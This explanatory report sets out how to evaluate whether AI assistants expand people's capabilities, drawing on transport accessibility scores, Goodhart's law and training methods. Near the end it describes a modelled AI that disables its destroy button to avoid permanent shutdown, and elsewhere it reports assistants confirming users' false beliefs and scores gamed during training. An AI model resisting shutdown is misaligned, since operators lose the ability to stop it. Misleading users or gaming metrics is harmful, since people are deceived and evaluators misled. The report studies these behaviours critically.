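
To reduce this problem, some researchers study young people who live with their parents and so did not choose their address. But their parents did choose it, and success at work often runs in families. A more convincing approach is to follow workers who lost their jobs involuntarily. Bastiaanssen and colleagues found two US studies that did this, and in both, people with better access to jobs by public transport spent less time unemployed.

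Planners can misjudge the effects of a new railway if they track places instead of people. The review cites a 2019 study by Tyndall in which new light rail stations raised employment rates in nearby neighbourhoods but displaced low-skilled workers to isolated ones. Part of the apparent gain could therefore come from a change in who lived near the stations.

People also sort themselves among AI assistants. Users of a useless assistant will do well if confident, well-organised people are the first to adopt it, and users of a helpful one will do badly if they mostly turn to it in a crisis.

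### Nearby amenities and local trips

*The 15-minute City Quantified Using Human Mobility Data* (Abbiasov, Heine and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger link between access and behaviour. In a "15-minute city", residents can meet their daily needs within a short walk from home. The researchers scored US neighbourhoods by the number of shops, schools, clinics and other basic amenities within a 15-minute walk. They then used location data from about 40 million smartphones to calculate the share of residents' trips to such amenities that stayed within that walking distance.

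In the median neighbourhood, the share was 14 per cent. It was close to zero in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the worst access and averaged 58 per cent in the tenth with the best. Differences in access accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between neighbourhoods in the same city, and 84 per cent of the variation between cities.

The link is so strong partly because this outcome is very close to the score. Residents with no amenities within a 15-minute walk can't visit any within that distance, so the two measures are bound to agree to some extent, whereas employment depends on many more things.

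Cause and effect could also run the other way, since shops may open where people already like to walk. To address this, Abbiasov and colleagues used New York's 1961 zoning code, which limited how much commercial floor space owners could build in each district. Districts with looser limits have more amenities today. If the old limits affect today's trips only through nearby amenities, comparing trips in strict and loose districts shows the effect of access. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The researchers estimated that moving up one percentile in access raised the local share of trips by 1.23 percentage points.

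The zoning code does not solve the problem of sorting, because people who like short trips can still move to districts with many shops. Abbiasov and colleagues repeated the analysis in areas where an unusually large share of residents had grown up locally, and got a similar estimate. They still describe their result as only a step towards establishing the cause.

But a larger share of local trips is not necessarily good. Residents of the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods made 41 per cent of their trips locally, against 11 per cent in the richest tenth, and few people would conclude that the poorer residents lived better. In low-income neighbourhoods, more local travel went with less contact between income groups. The researchers' index of segregation in daily life rose from 71.4 where residents travelled locally least to 75.2 where they did so most. In high-income neighbourhoods, the pattern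 was reversed.

The same amenities can also change people's behaviour differently depending on their income. In a study of Bogotá, Heroy, Loaiza and colleagues (2022) found that having more amenities within about a kilometre was associated with more walking and less driving only among the wealthiest residents. Among poorer and middle-income residents, it was associated with shorter bus trips. A planner who measured only walking would have concluded that poorer residents gained nothing.

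### New supermarkets and diet

Diet depends less directly on access than local trips do. The richest quarter of US households buy groceries 0.56 standard deviations healthier than those of the poorest quarter. Many policymakers have blamed this gap on "food deserts", areas where healthy food is scarce or expensive, and governments have spent millions of dollars to attract grocers to them.

In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in three ways, using purchase records from about 61,000 households a year and the locations of all 6,721 supermarkets that opened between 2004 and 2016.

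| Test | Comparison | Share of the gap between rich and poor that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| New supermarkets | The same households before and after one opens nearby | At most about 1.5% |
| Moving home | The same households before and after they move to an area with different eating habits | At most 2–3% |
| Simulation | Poor households with their own shops and prices, and with those that rich households have | About 10% |

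The first two tests reduce the problem of sorting because they compare each household with itself. People may still move because they have decided to eat better, but that would make the effect of moving look larger than it is.

New supermarkets made little difference because most people already shopped at a supermarket. Even households in postal areas without one bought 85 per cent of their groceries from supermarkets. When one opened nearby, they mostly switched from another supermarket, not from a convenience store. The opening would have sharply raised a neighbourhood's accessibility score, but its main effect was to shorten the trip to buy similar food.

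In the simulation, the other 90 per cent of the gap came from differences in what people wanted to buy. For every 1,000 calories, the richest quarter of households would pay $1.14 for the healthiest mix of foods instead of the least healthy, while the poorest quarter would pay $0.43. Education accounted for about a fifth of the income-related differences in preferences, and nutrition knowledge for another 14 per cent.

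The study excludes restaurant meals and, for most households, loose fruit and vegetables. It also follows households for only a few years after they move, so it could miss slow changes in taste. New supermarkets can still be worthwhile, because a shorter trip saves time and money even if people buy the same food.

An assistant that drafts letters for tenants could have a similar effect if an advice office already writes them for free. Tenants might each save an afternoon without recovering any more deposits than before. An evaluator should therefore find out how people reach each goal now, and measure the time they save as well as whether they succeed.

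### Calculated and reported access

Sometimes a score fails to predict outcomes because it overstates the access people have. *What are we missing when we measure accessibility?* (Ryan and Pereira, 2021) compares calculated and self-reported access among people aged 65 to 79 in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. The calculations used door-to-door travel times to supermarkets and health centres, while survey respondents reported what they felt able to reach and how. Standard calculations tended to overestimate access and underestimate inequality.

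One oversight can cause both errors. Suppose ten neighbours live ten minutes' walk from a supermarket. A calculation based on travel time gives all ten the same access. If four of them can't walk that far on an icy pavement, only six have access, and the calculation misses a large inequality.

*Accessibility challenges for older adults in South Manchester* found that older people may find travel takes a lot of effort even where access looks high, partly because of fear and stress. Similarly, a claimant who can complete an appeal with an AI assistant but dreads every step could get full marks on a test that records only success.

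Self-reports can also be wrong. Someone who has stopped going out may say she can reach everything she needs because she has stopped wanting the rest. People may also overestimate what an assistant lets them do until they try it. An evaluator should collect both test results and self-reports, and investigate cases where they conflict. If a test suggests a tenant can achieve a goal but she believes she can't, watching her try it at home will often show why.

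### The value of unused options

A study of outcomes can also miss a benefit, because an option may be valuable to someone who never uses it. Suppose a worker drives to her job but lives near a bus route. Each year, her car has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action for a month. Without the bus she would lose £1,500 in wages, and with it she would lose £100. The route saves her an average of £140 a year, but in nine years out of ten she doesn't use it. A one-year study would probably find that the route made no difference to her.

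Economists call this benefit "option value", although some use the term only for any amount above £140 that she would pay for the security of having the bus. If freedom also matters for its own sake, as in Foster's example of the graduate Jill, no study of outcomes can measure that part of its value.

Unused options can also affect how other people behave. A landlord may return a deposit promptly because he knows the tenant could easily take him to a tribunal. She never files a claim, so an evaluator would have to count returned deposits rather than claims to see the benefit.

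But option value can become an excuse for a score that predicts nothing, since anyone could argue that its benefits lie in options nobody has needed yet. To prevent this, the evaluator should write down before the trial when each option should matter, then create that situation for some participants. For example, these participants could receive a practice eviction notice without warning and have a week to prepare a reply. If those with higher scores handle it no better, option value is a poor defence of the score.

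### Conversations that may disempower people

Much of the evidence on how AI assistants affect people comes from conversation records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

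- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user relies on the assistant for moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that should reflect their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

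One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Of the three kinds of potential, reality distortion was most often rated severe, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rated severe less often, but each in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

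The researchers mostly measured potential harm because they could rarely tell from a conversation what the user did next. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

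An opportunity score could miss this kind of harm. A woman who regrets sending a message an AI wrote for her could still have written her own, so her capability has not fallen. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction between outcomes and capacities. An evaluator should record regretted actions and false beliefs separately from the score.

Approval ratings would not reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgements against their own values, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People can't complain about a false belief that they don't recognise, so satisfaction is a poor outcome for validating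 a score. For the same reason, the 78 per cent preference for the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained is limited evidence.

Sharma and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They studied one company's assistant and looked at each conversation in isolation. Users who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. More than 95 per cent of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale this standard counts "moderate" as agreement with "severe". Because severe cases are rare, even small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

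Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started giving ratings. They call for randomised trials, which could separate these explanations. They cite two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being from sustained use of AI. An assistant could still help people with practical goals without changing their overall well-being.

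### Scoring replies instead of effects

Benchmarks can test an assistant before anyone uses it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested assistants for six behaviours that they think support people's ability to shape their own future: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

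The benchmark has 3,000 tests, each a message from an imaginary user. Language models write the messages, check their quality and grade the replies. A reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result but does not want a direct explanation. A reply that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment kept all ten points, while one that explained the answer got zero.

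Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency across 25 models, with large differences between behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so an average score could hide a serious weakness.

The researchers also compared the grades from four leading models. For some of the replies, they checked those grades against the judgements of 468 people in a preregistered study, whose plan they had recorded in advance. Such a comparison can show whether automatic grades match people's opinions of a reply, but not how the reply would affect someone who received it.

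The statistics student is fictional, so the benchmark cannot show whether a real student would think hard about the guiding questions or close the window and copy the answer from somewhere else. Similarly, a clarifying question can prevent a mistake, but Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick best guess. They describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage using it as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. An evaluator could use it to spot worrying behaviour with little effort, then test in a trial whether that behaviour affects people.

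### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Even when an assistant expands what people can do, a later step may limit the benefit. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that as AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, choosing which ones to pursue becomes a central problem. Researchers must start choosing before any idea reaches a laboratory, because every simulation and model call costs money.

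Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of 12 hypotheses a month and can test ten. With an AI assistant they think of 30 but can still test only ten, so their backlog grows by 20 a month instead of two. A score that counted hypotheses would rise by 150 per cent, but if one test in ten succeeds, the scientists would still make one discovery a month. The extra ideas help only if they can pick better ones to test. If careful selection raised the success rate to 15 per cent, discoveries would rise by half, still much less than the score. A growing backlog is therefore not necessarily bad, since it may contain better ideas than before.

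Benefits to individual scientists may not add up to the same benefit for science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them but narrow the range of topics that scientists collectively study. An evaluator who looked only at individual careers would miss this narrowing.

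### A trial that tests the score

Giving one assistant to half the participants and nothing to the rest can show whether that assistant helps, but it is a weak test of the score, because even a worthless score would correctly predict which group does better half the time. Validating the score requires several assistants with clearly different scores. With three assistants and a fourth group that gets only the usual help, there are 24 possible ways to rank the groups' results, so a worthless score would have a 1 in 24 chance of predicting the right ranking.

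The evaluator should first calculate the scores using different people and tasks, and publish the order they predict. If the same attempts produced both the score and the outcome, good luck would raise both and make the score look more accurate than it is. Randomly assigning participants to the four groups then prevents sorting. Each group needs about 390 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, or about 1,560 people for the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

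Some participants will ignore the assistant they receive. The evaluator should still compare whole groups, because leaving out non-users would bring sorting back. Suppose 60 per cent of the group given the assistant use it, and the whole group's success rate is 6 percentage points higher than that of the group with the usual help. If the offer made no difference to non-users, the average gain among users is 10 points.

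Before anyone knows who will be in which group, participants should write down their goals for the coming year, how much each one matters and what would count as success. An assistant then can't improve its results by persuading people to want something easier. At the end, participants should say which goals they have dropped and whether they are glad they did. Some changes of mind are welcome, as when a tenant learns that her claim is hopeless and stops wasting time on it.

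The evaluator should follow up after three months and again after a year, since a dispute over a deposit can take months and participants may not regret a decision until later. Records of bank payments and tribunal decisions are better evidence of success than participants' memory alone. The evaluator should also record where each failed attempt stopped. If most claims are stuck waiting for a hearing, an assistant that writes better letters will not help much. A person should conduct the follow-up rather than the assistant, because participants who regret the assistant's advice may have stopped using it.

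A final test measures what people can do when the assistant is unavailable. After six months, everyone gets a new practice task. A randomly chosen half of each group does it alone, and the other half uses an assistant, some of them for the first time. The table gives invented results for one assistant.

| Group | Success alone at the start | Success alone after six months | Success with the assistant after six months |
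|---|---|---|---|
| Usual help only | 40% | 45% | 65% |
| Assistant for six months | 40% | 35% | 70% |

Regular users succeed 70 per cent of the time with the assistant and 35 per cent without it, but part of that difference comes from doing worse alone. The group without the assistant reached 45 per cent, so six months of use lowered regular users' unaided success by 10 points. Comparing them with their own starting rate of 40 per cent would understate the loss, because the other group improved over the same period. Practice with the assistant added 5 points to their assisted success, since first-time users reached 65 per cent. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, less educated users kept a little of their gain when they lost the assistant, but they had used it for only one task.

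Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered because they rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. By the table's figures, regular users still do better on average than people who never had the assistant, unless it is unavailable for more than about 71 per cent of tasks. But a tenant who has to answer questions alone at an eviction hearing may need the skill she has lost. The evaluator should report the loss separately for goals like hers and measure it with practice tasks, so that nobody loses the assistant during a real dispute.

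## Using the score to make decisions or train a model

A score that predicts people's outcomes in a trial may stop predicting them once money or training depends on it. If a council pays for whichever assistant lets tenants reach the most goals, a developer can win the contract by helping with the hardest goals on the list or by refining its help with the easiest. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Transport officials have already used accessibility scores in spending and planning decisions, and their experience shows some of what can go wrong.

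### How Virginia ranks transport projects

A 2014 law required Virginia to rank many of its transport projects with a formula, now called SMART SCALE. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *SMART SCALE Technical Guide* (2025) describes the earlier process as politically driven and opaque. In the sixth round, the state awarded $983.6 million to 53 applicants after considering 270 applications (Cline, 2025, *Va. transportation board approves nearly $1 billion in funding for SMART SCALE*).

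State staff calculate each score in five steps:

1. Estimate the project's effects on safety, congestion, accessibility, economic development and the environment.
2. On each measure, give the best project in the state 100 points and every other project a proportion of that.
3. Combine the points using weights that vary by region. Accessibility gets 25 per cent in Northern Virginia and 10 per cent in most rural areas.
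4. Increase the total by up to 100 per cent if the project serves places where people live and work close to shops and services.
5. Divide the result by the state money requested, in tens of millions of dollars.

Most of the accessibility points depend on how many more jobs the average resident could reach within 45 minutes by car, or 60 minutes by other means. Nearer jobs get more weight, which is the compromise Verma and colleagues propose between counting all reachable jobs equally and using gradual decay. A fifth of the accessibility points depend on the same calculation for disadvantaged residents. Access to jobs therefore makes up 20 per cent of the total weight in Northern Virginia and 8 per cent in most rural areas.

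The stated weights can be misleading. In the Board's worked example, congestion has a weight of 45 per cent and safety 15 per cent, but safety adds 0.62 points to the project's total and congestion only 0.50. This is because one huge project sets the top of the congestion scale, so nearly every other project scores close to zero on it. An evaluator who combines several measures should check how much each one changes the results, as well as its stated weight.

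### Scoring against the best competitor

Because the best project always gets 100, a project's points depend on its competitors. A plan to widen Interstate 64 and its High Rise Bridge got 24.3 points for congestion in the first round and 100 in the second, because a larger project had left the competition. The Board acknowledges that the benefits of the bridge had not quadrupled.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two projects request the same amount, and only congestion (45 per cent) and accessibility (25 per cent) matter.

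| | Congestion points | Accessibility points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, large rival present | 20 | 40 | 19.0 |
| Bus line, large rival present | 10 | 60 | 19.5 |
| Bridge, large rival gone | 100 | 40 | 55.0 |
| Bus line, large rival gone | 50 | 60 | 37.5 |

The bus line ranks above the bridge when the large project is among the options and below it when the large project is removed, although neither the bus line nor the bridge has changed. Rankings of AI assistants could reverse in the same way if an evaluator scored each one as a percentage of the best. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the scale before the test, for example by counting goals attained.

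### Small requests and split projects

Dividing by the money requested makes sense when the budget is limited, because it favours projects that do the most good per dollar. But the divisor includes only state money. The project in the Board's example costs $20 million and has a benefit of 2.30. The project scores 1.15 if the applicant asks the state for the full cost, and 1.85 if the applicant asks for $12.4 million and finds the rest elsewhere. At $6.2 million, it would score 3.71. The Board wants applicants to contribute, but the rule also gives an advantage to places that can afford to contribute. A presentation to the Commonwealth Transportation Board (2026) listed this advantage among the concerns people had raised, along with the reward for small projects.

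The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *SMART SCALE Process Review Summary* (2023) found that the state funded projects requesting less than $10 million just over twice as often as larger ones. These smaller projects made up 78 per cent of those selected but received 33 per cent of the money. Small projects may be better value, but applicants may also have learned to submit parts of larger ones. In Information Charlottesville's *Work continues to prepare candidate projects for VDOT’s next Smart Scale Round* (2025), the county supervisor Ned Gallaway complains that the process has encouraged applications that address only part of an intersection.

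Suppose a project's score is its benefit per $10 million spent. Rebuilding a whole intersection costs $20 million and has a benefit of 4, so it scores 2. One corner costs $5 million and provides half the benefit, so it scores 4, while the other three together score 1.3. A county that needs a score of 3 to win funding will apply for the one corner and may never fix the rest. Adapting to the rules this way isn't fraud, and the first corner may well be worth fixing. But it does harm if the corners work properly only when they are rebuilt together.

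An AI developer could do something similar by building an assistant that drafts a tenant's claim but leaves her to file it and attend the hearing. Drafting might raise the score most per pound spent, but a tenant who can't do the rest still won't recover her deposit. An evaluator can prevent this by giving credit only for the completed goal.

### Changing the formula

People also try to change a formula once money depends on it. A bill introduced in the Virginia General Assembly in 2018 would have replaced the limits of 45 and 60 minutes with 60 miles for all trips. Under that rule, making a road faster would not have brought any more jobs within the limit. The Board's rules still use minutes.

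In December 2023, the Board's staff recommended using land use to multiply a project's other points. WYDaily (2023) reports that the Board instead voted to drop land use altogether. One member feared that the multiplier would let projects overtake others with much higher scores, while the state's transportation secretary warned that removing land use might break the law. The current rules include the multiplier, which raises the project's benefit by 73 per cent in the Board's worked example.

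Other revisions correct errors. Henrico Citizen's *Virginia to conduct in depth review of SMART SCALE process* reports that the state removed drunk-driving crashes from the safety score because unsafe roads probably did not cause them. Evaluators of AI assistants will need to make similar corrections. They should also recalculate old results with the new formula so that readers can see which changes come from the assistants and which from the formula.

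Virginia has some useful safeguards. Staff publish the scores at least 150 days before the Board decides. A second analyst rescores a random 10 per cent of projects without seeing the first result, which can catch mistakes and inconsistent judgements but not flaws in the formula. A Board member who wants to depart from the staff's recommendations has to give a reason and win a majority vote.

### A national connectivity score

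English officials have used accessibility in planning for longer, but it has influenced spending less directly. In 2003 the Social Exclusion Unit, a team within the British government, reported that poor transport was keeping people from work and services, and the government then asked councils to plan for better access. The official statistics for this kind of planning covered journey times to eight kinds of service. The Department for Transport's *Transport connectivity metric* (2025) explains that these statistics took so long to produce that they were increasingly out of date when they appeared. The last edition was for 2019, and the Department has since discontinued them.

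The replacement gives every small area in England and Wales a score from 0 to 100. Analysts find every job, home, shop, school, clinic and other destination within 60 minutes. They give each one less value the longer it takes to reach, and less credit for each extra destination of the same type. They then divide the area's total by the total for the best-connected area. Public transport makes up about 52 per cent of the overall score, walking about 40 per cent and cycling about 8 per cent.

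The score leaves out driving, which is a policy choice. Nine areas in ten score at least 75 for driving, compared with 41 for public transport, so including cars would bring rural scores much closer to urban ones. The Department for Transport's *Applying Connectivity Tool* tells planners not to base decisions on the driving scores, because the aim is to guide new building towards places where people can manage without a car. A planner who wanted to know what rural residents can reach today would need a different score.

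The Department also uses the same national decay curves everywhere, which avoids the bias that comes from fitting curves to local trips in places with bad buses. It says it chose national curves to avoid feedback loops.

Its scale is less successful because it scores each area relative to the best one. Suppose the best area's raw total rises from 60 to 75 while a village's rises from 30 to 33. The village's score falls from 50 to 44, although its residents can reach more than before. The old statistics avoided this problem because they were in minutes. The Department also describes an area with a score of 50 as half as connected as the best one, but part of the score is a logarithm. If analysts divide the number of reachable jobs by the official minimum of 100 before taking the logarithm, a place with 10,000 jobs within reach scores half as much as a place with a million. With a minimum of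 1,000, it would score a third as much.

The Department for Transport's *Interpreting Connectivity Scores and the Connectivity Matrix* reduces the risk of misuse by telling planners to compare similar places. A site with a score of 57 is in the bottom 30 per cent nationally but in the top 20 per cent for small rural towns. A planner who refused permission to every site below 60 would block building in most of these towns, including the best-connected parts of many of them.

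The government opened the tool to public bodies in June 2025 and to everyone that December (Wired-Gov, *Launching the Connectivity Tool*), so gaming is still a fear here rather than a documented problem. The most likely way to game the score is to exploit what it leaves out. It excludes fares and is calculated as if every bus ran on time, so a council could raise it by adding services to the timetable that are expensive to use or often fail to turn up.

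### Training an assistant to stop at decisions

Training can put much more pressure on a score than funding does. A council chooses among a few assistants, whereas a training run may adjust a model thousands of times in whatever direction raises its score. Empower, the method that Ellis and colleagues developed for coding assistants, is a fairly gentle case. It does not calculate a person's empowerment and push it upwards. It uses the idea of empowerment to choose which text the assistant should learn to write:

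1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely it finds each following token, which is a symbol or a piece of a word. This model does not see the problem that the program solves.
3. Multiply the probabilities together as the passage gets longer.
4. Keep the longest passage whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η).
5. Train the assistant to write that passage and then stop.

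The number η (eta) sets how low the combined probability of the tokens can fall before the assistant stops writing. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The combined probability is 0.90 after the first token, then falls to 0.72, 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. With η = 4, the threshold is 0.0625, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so it learns to write only one.

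The link to empowerment is an inequality. What a person's next action tells an observer about the future cannot exceed the observer's uncertainty about that action:

I(A; S) ≤ H(A)

If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant may as well do it. But an action that is hard to predict can also make no difference.

### How Empower performed

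In the study, 18 participants each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

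Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more, though with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 94 per cent. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which participants accepted 8.1 per cent. The other assistant made about 333, of which they accepted 6.2 per cent. That is about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, so a company that judged its product by the number of accepted suggestions would have chosen the assistant that most participants said they would enjoy using less.

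The study did not show whether people wrote better programs. To test that, the researchers used a language model as a simulated programmer on 554 problems. They reported that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained to copy human code. The detailed results show smaller gains across six combinations of models, ranging from 31 to 191 per cent over a baseline trained to write the next 20 tokens and from 19 to 175 per cent over the untrained assistant. Ellis and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract keeps the 78 per cent preference figure but omits the 192 per cent gain.

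The simulation also shows that a designer who uses acceptance rate as a proxy for helpfulness can favour the less helpful assistant. Short suggestions are easy to accept even if they don't help much. In one combination, the simulated programmer accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, and 32 per cent of Empower's. But the programmer solved only 16 per cent of the problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 28 per cent with Empower.

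To account for effort, the researchers multiplied each success by 0.999^(0.1r + 0.5w), where r is the number of tokens the programmer had to read and w the number they had to write. A correct program that took 500 tokens of reading and 200 of writing counts as 0.86 of a success. The formula is exponential distance decay with reading and writing in place of minutes. Empower also scored higher on this measure, which is fairly good evidence in its favor because the assistant was not trained on this measure.

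### Predictable choices that matter

Predictability is a reasonable guide in programming, where much of the text is routine, but it is riskier when most people make the same choice and a few badly need a different one. Suppose a form asks whether a tenant accepts her landlord's deductions from the deposit, and 95 per cent of tenants tick "yes". That answer carries only 0.07 bits of surprise, so an assistant trained with Empower would learn to tick "yes". For the one tenant in 20 who wants to dispute the deductions, this could be the most important decision on the form.

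The same assistant would leave trivial choices to the user if they were hard to predict. If 32 fonts are equally popular, choosing one carries 5 bits of information, which is above the study's threshold. The assistant would therefore stop to let the tenant pick a font, even after deciding on her behalf to give up her deposit.

A programmer can at least reject a suggestion before it takes effect. Ellis and colleagues expect that the method could also train agents to carry out predictable actions automatically, which would remove that check. A designer who wanted to do this should first list the decisions that are serious or hard to reverse, and make the agent ask about them even when the answer is predictable.

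### How a proxy comes apart from its target

Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer tests many versions of an assistant, and each version's score equals its true benefit plus an independent error of the same typical size. The table gives the average result for the version with the highest score, in standard deviations of true benefit.

| Versions tested | Winner's score | Winner's true benefit |
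|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Testing more versions still helps here, but it also makes the score exaggerate the winning version's benefit more. A developer who reported the winning score would overstate that benefit by a factor of two.

The outcome is worse when raising the score uses up something valuable that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a tenant has ten minutes with an assistant, which can complete her forms or explain what she is signing. Neither is much use without the other, so the benefit is the minutes spent on forms multiplied by the minutes spent on explanation. The score counts only completed forms. An even split gives a benefit of 25. Spending eight minutes on forms instead of five raises the score by 60 per cent but cuts the benefit to 16, and spending all ten on forms gives the highest score but no benefit.

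A trial of ordinary assistants might not reveal this problem. If they all spent between one and five minutes on forms, those with higher scores would be better. Higher scores go with worse assistants only in the range that a model reaches later, during training, so the evaluator has to test the score again on the trained model.

### Limited maximisation

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to increase human power only "softly" because their measure will almost certainly miss something important and the AI's model of the world will contain mistakes. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

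2^(β_r Q)

where Q is the long-term human power it expects after that action, in bits, and β_r sets how strongly it maximises. An action that is one bit better than another is twice as likely when β_r is 1 and 32 times as likely when β_r is 5.

How well this works depends on the size of the error. Suppose an AI has 100 ordinary actions with equal scores and one harmful action whose score is 10 bits too high because of a flaw in the measure.

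| β_r | Chance of the harmful action | Preference for an action that is truly 1 bit better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 32 to 1 |

Limited maximisation protects well against the large error only when β_r is so low that the AI barely distinguishes good actions from mediocre ones. It also makes the AI take some actions that the measure correctly scores as bad. With β_r = 1 and two options, the AI would choose an option 3 bits worse than the other about 11 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham recognise this trade-off but do not say what β_r should be.

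The measure can lead to unwanted behaviour even when it contains no error. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, people can pause an AI or destroy it. Under most settings, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently end the help it gives people. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured human power. Most people operating such a system would want to be able to shut it down for good. A softer preference would make the AI disable the destroy button less often, but a designer who wants the button always to work should make that a separate rule.

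### Using the score as a floor

Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint. A designer could train an assistant for another purpose, such as completing tasks quickly, and reject any version that leaves people with less power than they had at the start. Once a version meets this requirement, raising its score further has no benefit, so there is less reason to exploit the measure's flaws.

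A rule that a person's power must never fall may be impossible to satisfy. A tenant who misses an appeal deadline loses an option whatever her AI assistant does. It is more realistic to compare her with similar tenants who have no assistant. The rule should also allow for legitimate losses, such as when a landlord has to repay a deposit.

If many versions score just above the floor, some will really be below it because of measurement error. To allow for this, the developer can set the floor higher than the level they need and retest the chosen version with new participants. The retest should include something that played no part in training, such as how well people explain what they signed. Developers often turn such a measure into another target by checking it after every version and keeping the versions that do well. It is safer to have someone outside the development team hold the test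 and run it once.

### One score or several

Several indicators are harder to exploit than one, and can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. Partly for this reason, Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating HumanAgencyBench as a leaderboard. But a decision-maker with ten indicators still has to choose, and may pick the ones that favour a decision already made. If four equally good assistants are ranked at random on ten independent indicators, each has a 94 per cent chance of coming first on at least one, so all four companies could probably advertise a win.

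A single number leaves less room for this. The 2026 list of SMART SCALE's strengths includes freedom from behind-the-scenes negotiation and describes the process as "Transparent! (but complex)". The Department for Transport worried that publishing two series at once would produce competing accounts of connectivity, and it makes the overall score the primary guide for planners. Both governments saw practical value in one main figure, though neither case proves that officials ignore dashboards.

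A buyer choosing among a few finished products can reasonably use one main score if it also sets minimum standards that a high score cannot offset. A council might rank assistants by the number of important goals tenants attain, but exclude any assistant that leaves more than 5 per cent of tenants misunderstanding what they signed. It should publish both rules before the test and, like Virginia's Board, give reasons if it departs from the result. Training needs stricter limits because the developer can search far more widely for a version that just passes. The developer should not use the main score alone to decide when to stop training or whether the model is fit to release.

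## A worked evaluation of two assistants

A council is choosing between two AI assistants, A and B, to help residents with housing, benefits and work. An evaluator tests both with 50 skilled users, who passed a short test of reading and filling in online forms, and 50 less skilled users, who failed it. The figures are invented, and simpler than real ones would be, so that readers can check each step with a calculator.

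### From test sessions to raw counts

The evaluator fixed a list of goals before the test. Users then tried randomly chosen goals from it, some with A, some with B and some with no assistant. A goal counted as reachable for a group if at least half of the users in that group who tried it achieved it within the time limit.

Suppose ten less skilled users try to book a repair inspection on their own, and two manage it within an hour. With A, four of ten do, and with B, eight do, six of them within ten minutes. The inspection is therefore newly reachable for less skilled users with B, but not with A.

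The time is the user's own effort, including checking and failed attempts. The evaluator does not count goals that people could already reach within an hour. If an assistant makes those goals quicker to reach, the evaluator reports the time saved separately. For simplicity, every newly reachable goal in the example takes either 10 or 60 minutes.

| Newly reachable goals per person | A, 10 minutes | A, 60 minutes | B, 10 minutes | B, 60 minutes |
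|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled users | 4 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| Less skilled users | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 19 | 9 | 4 |

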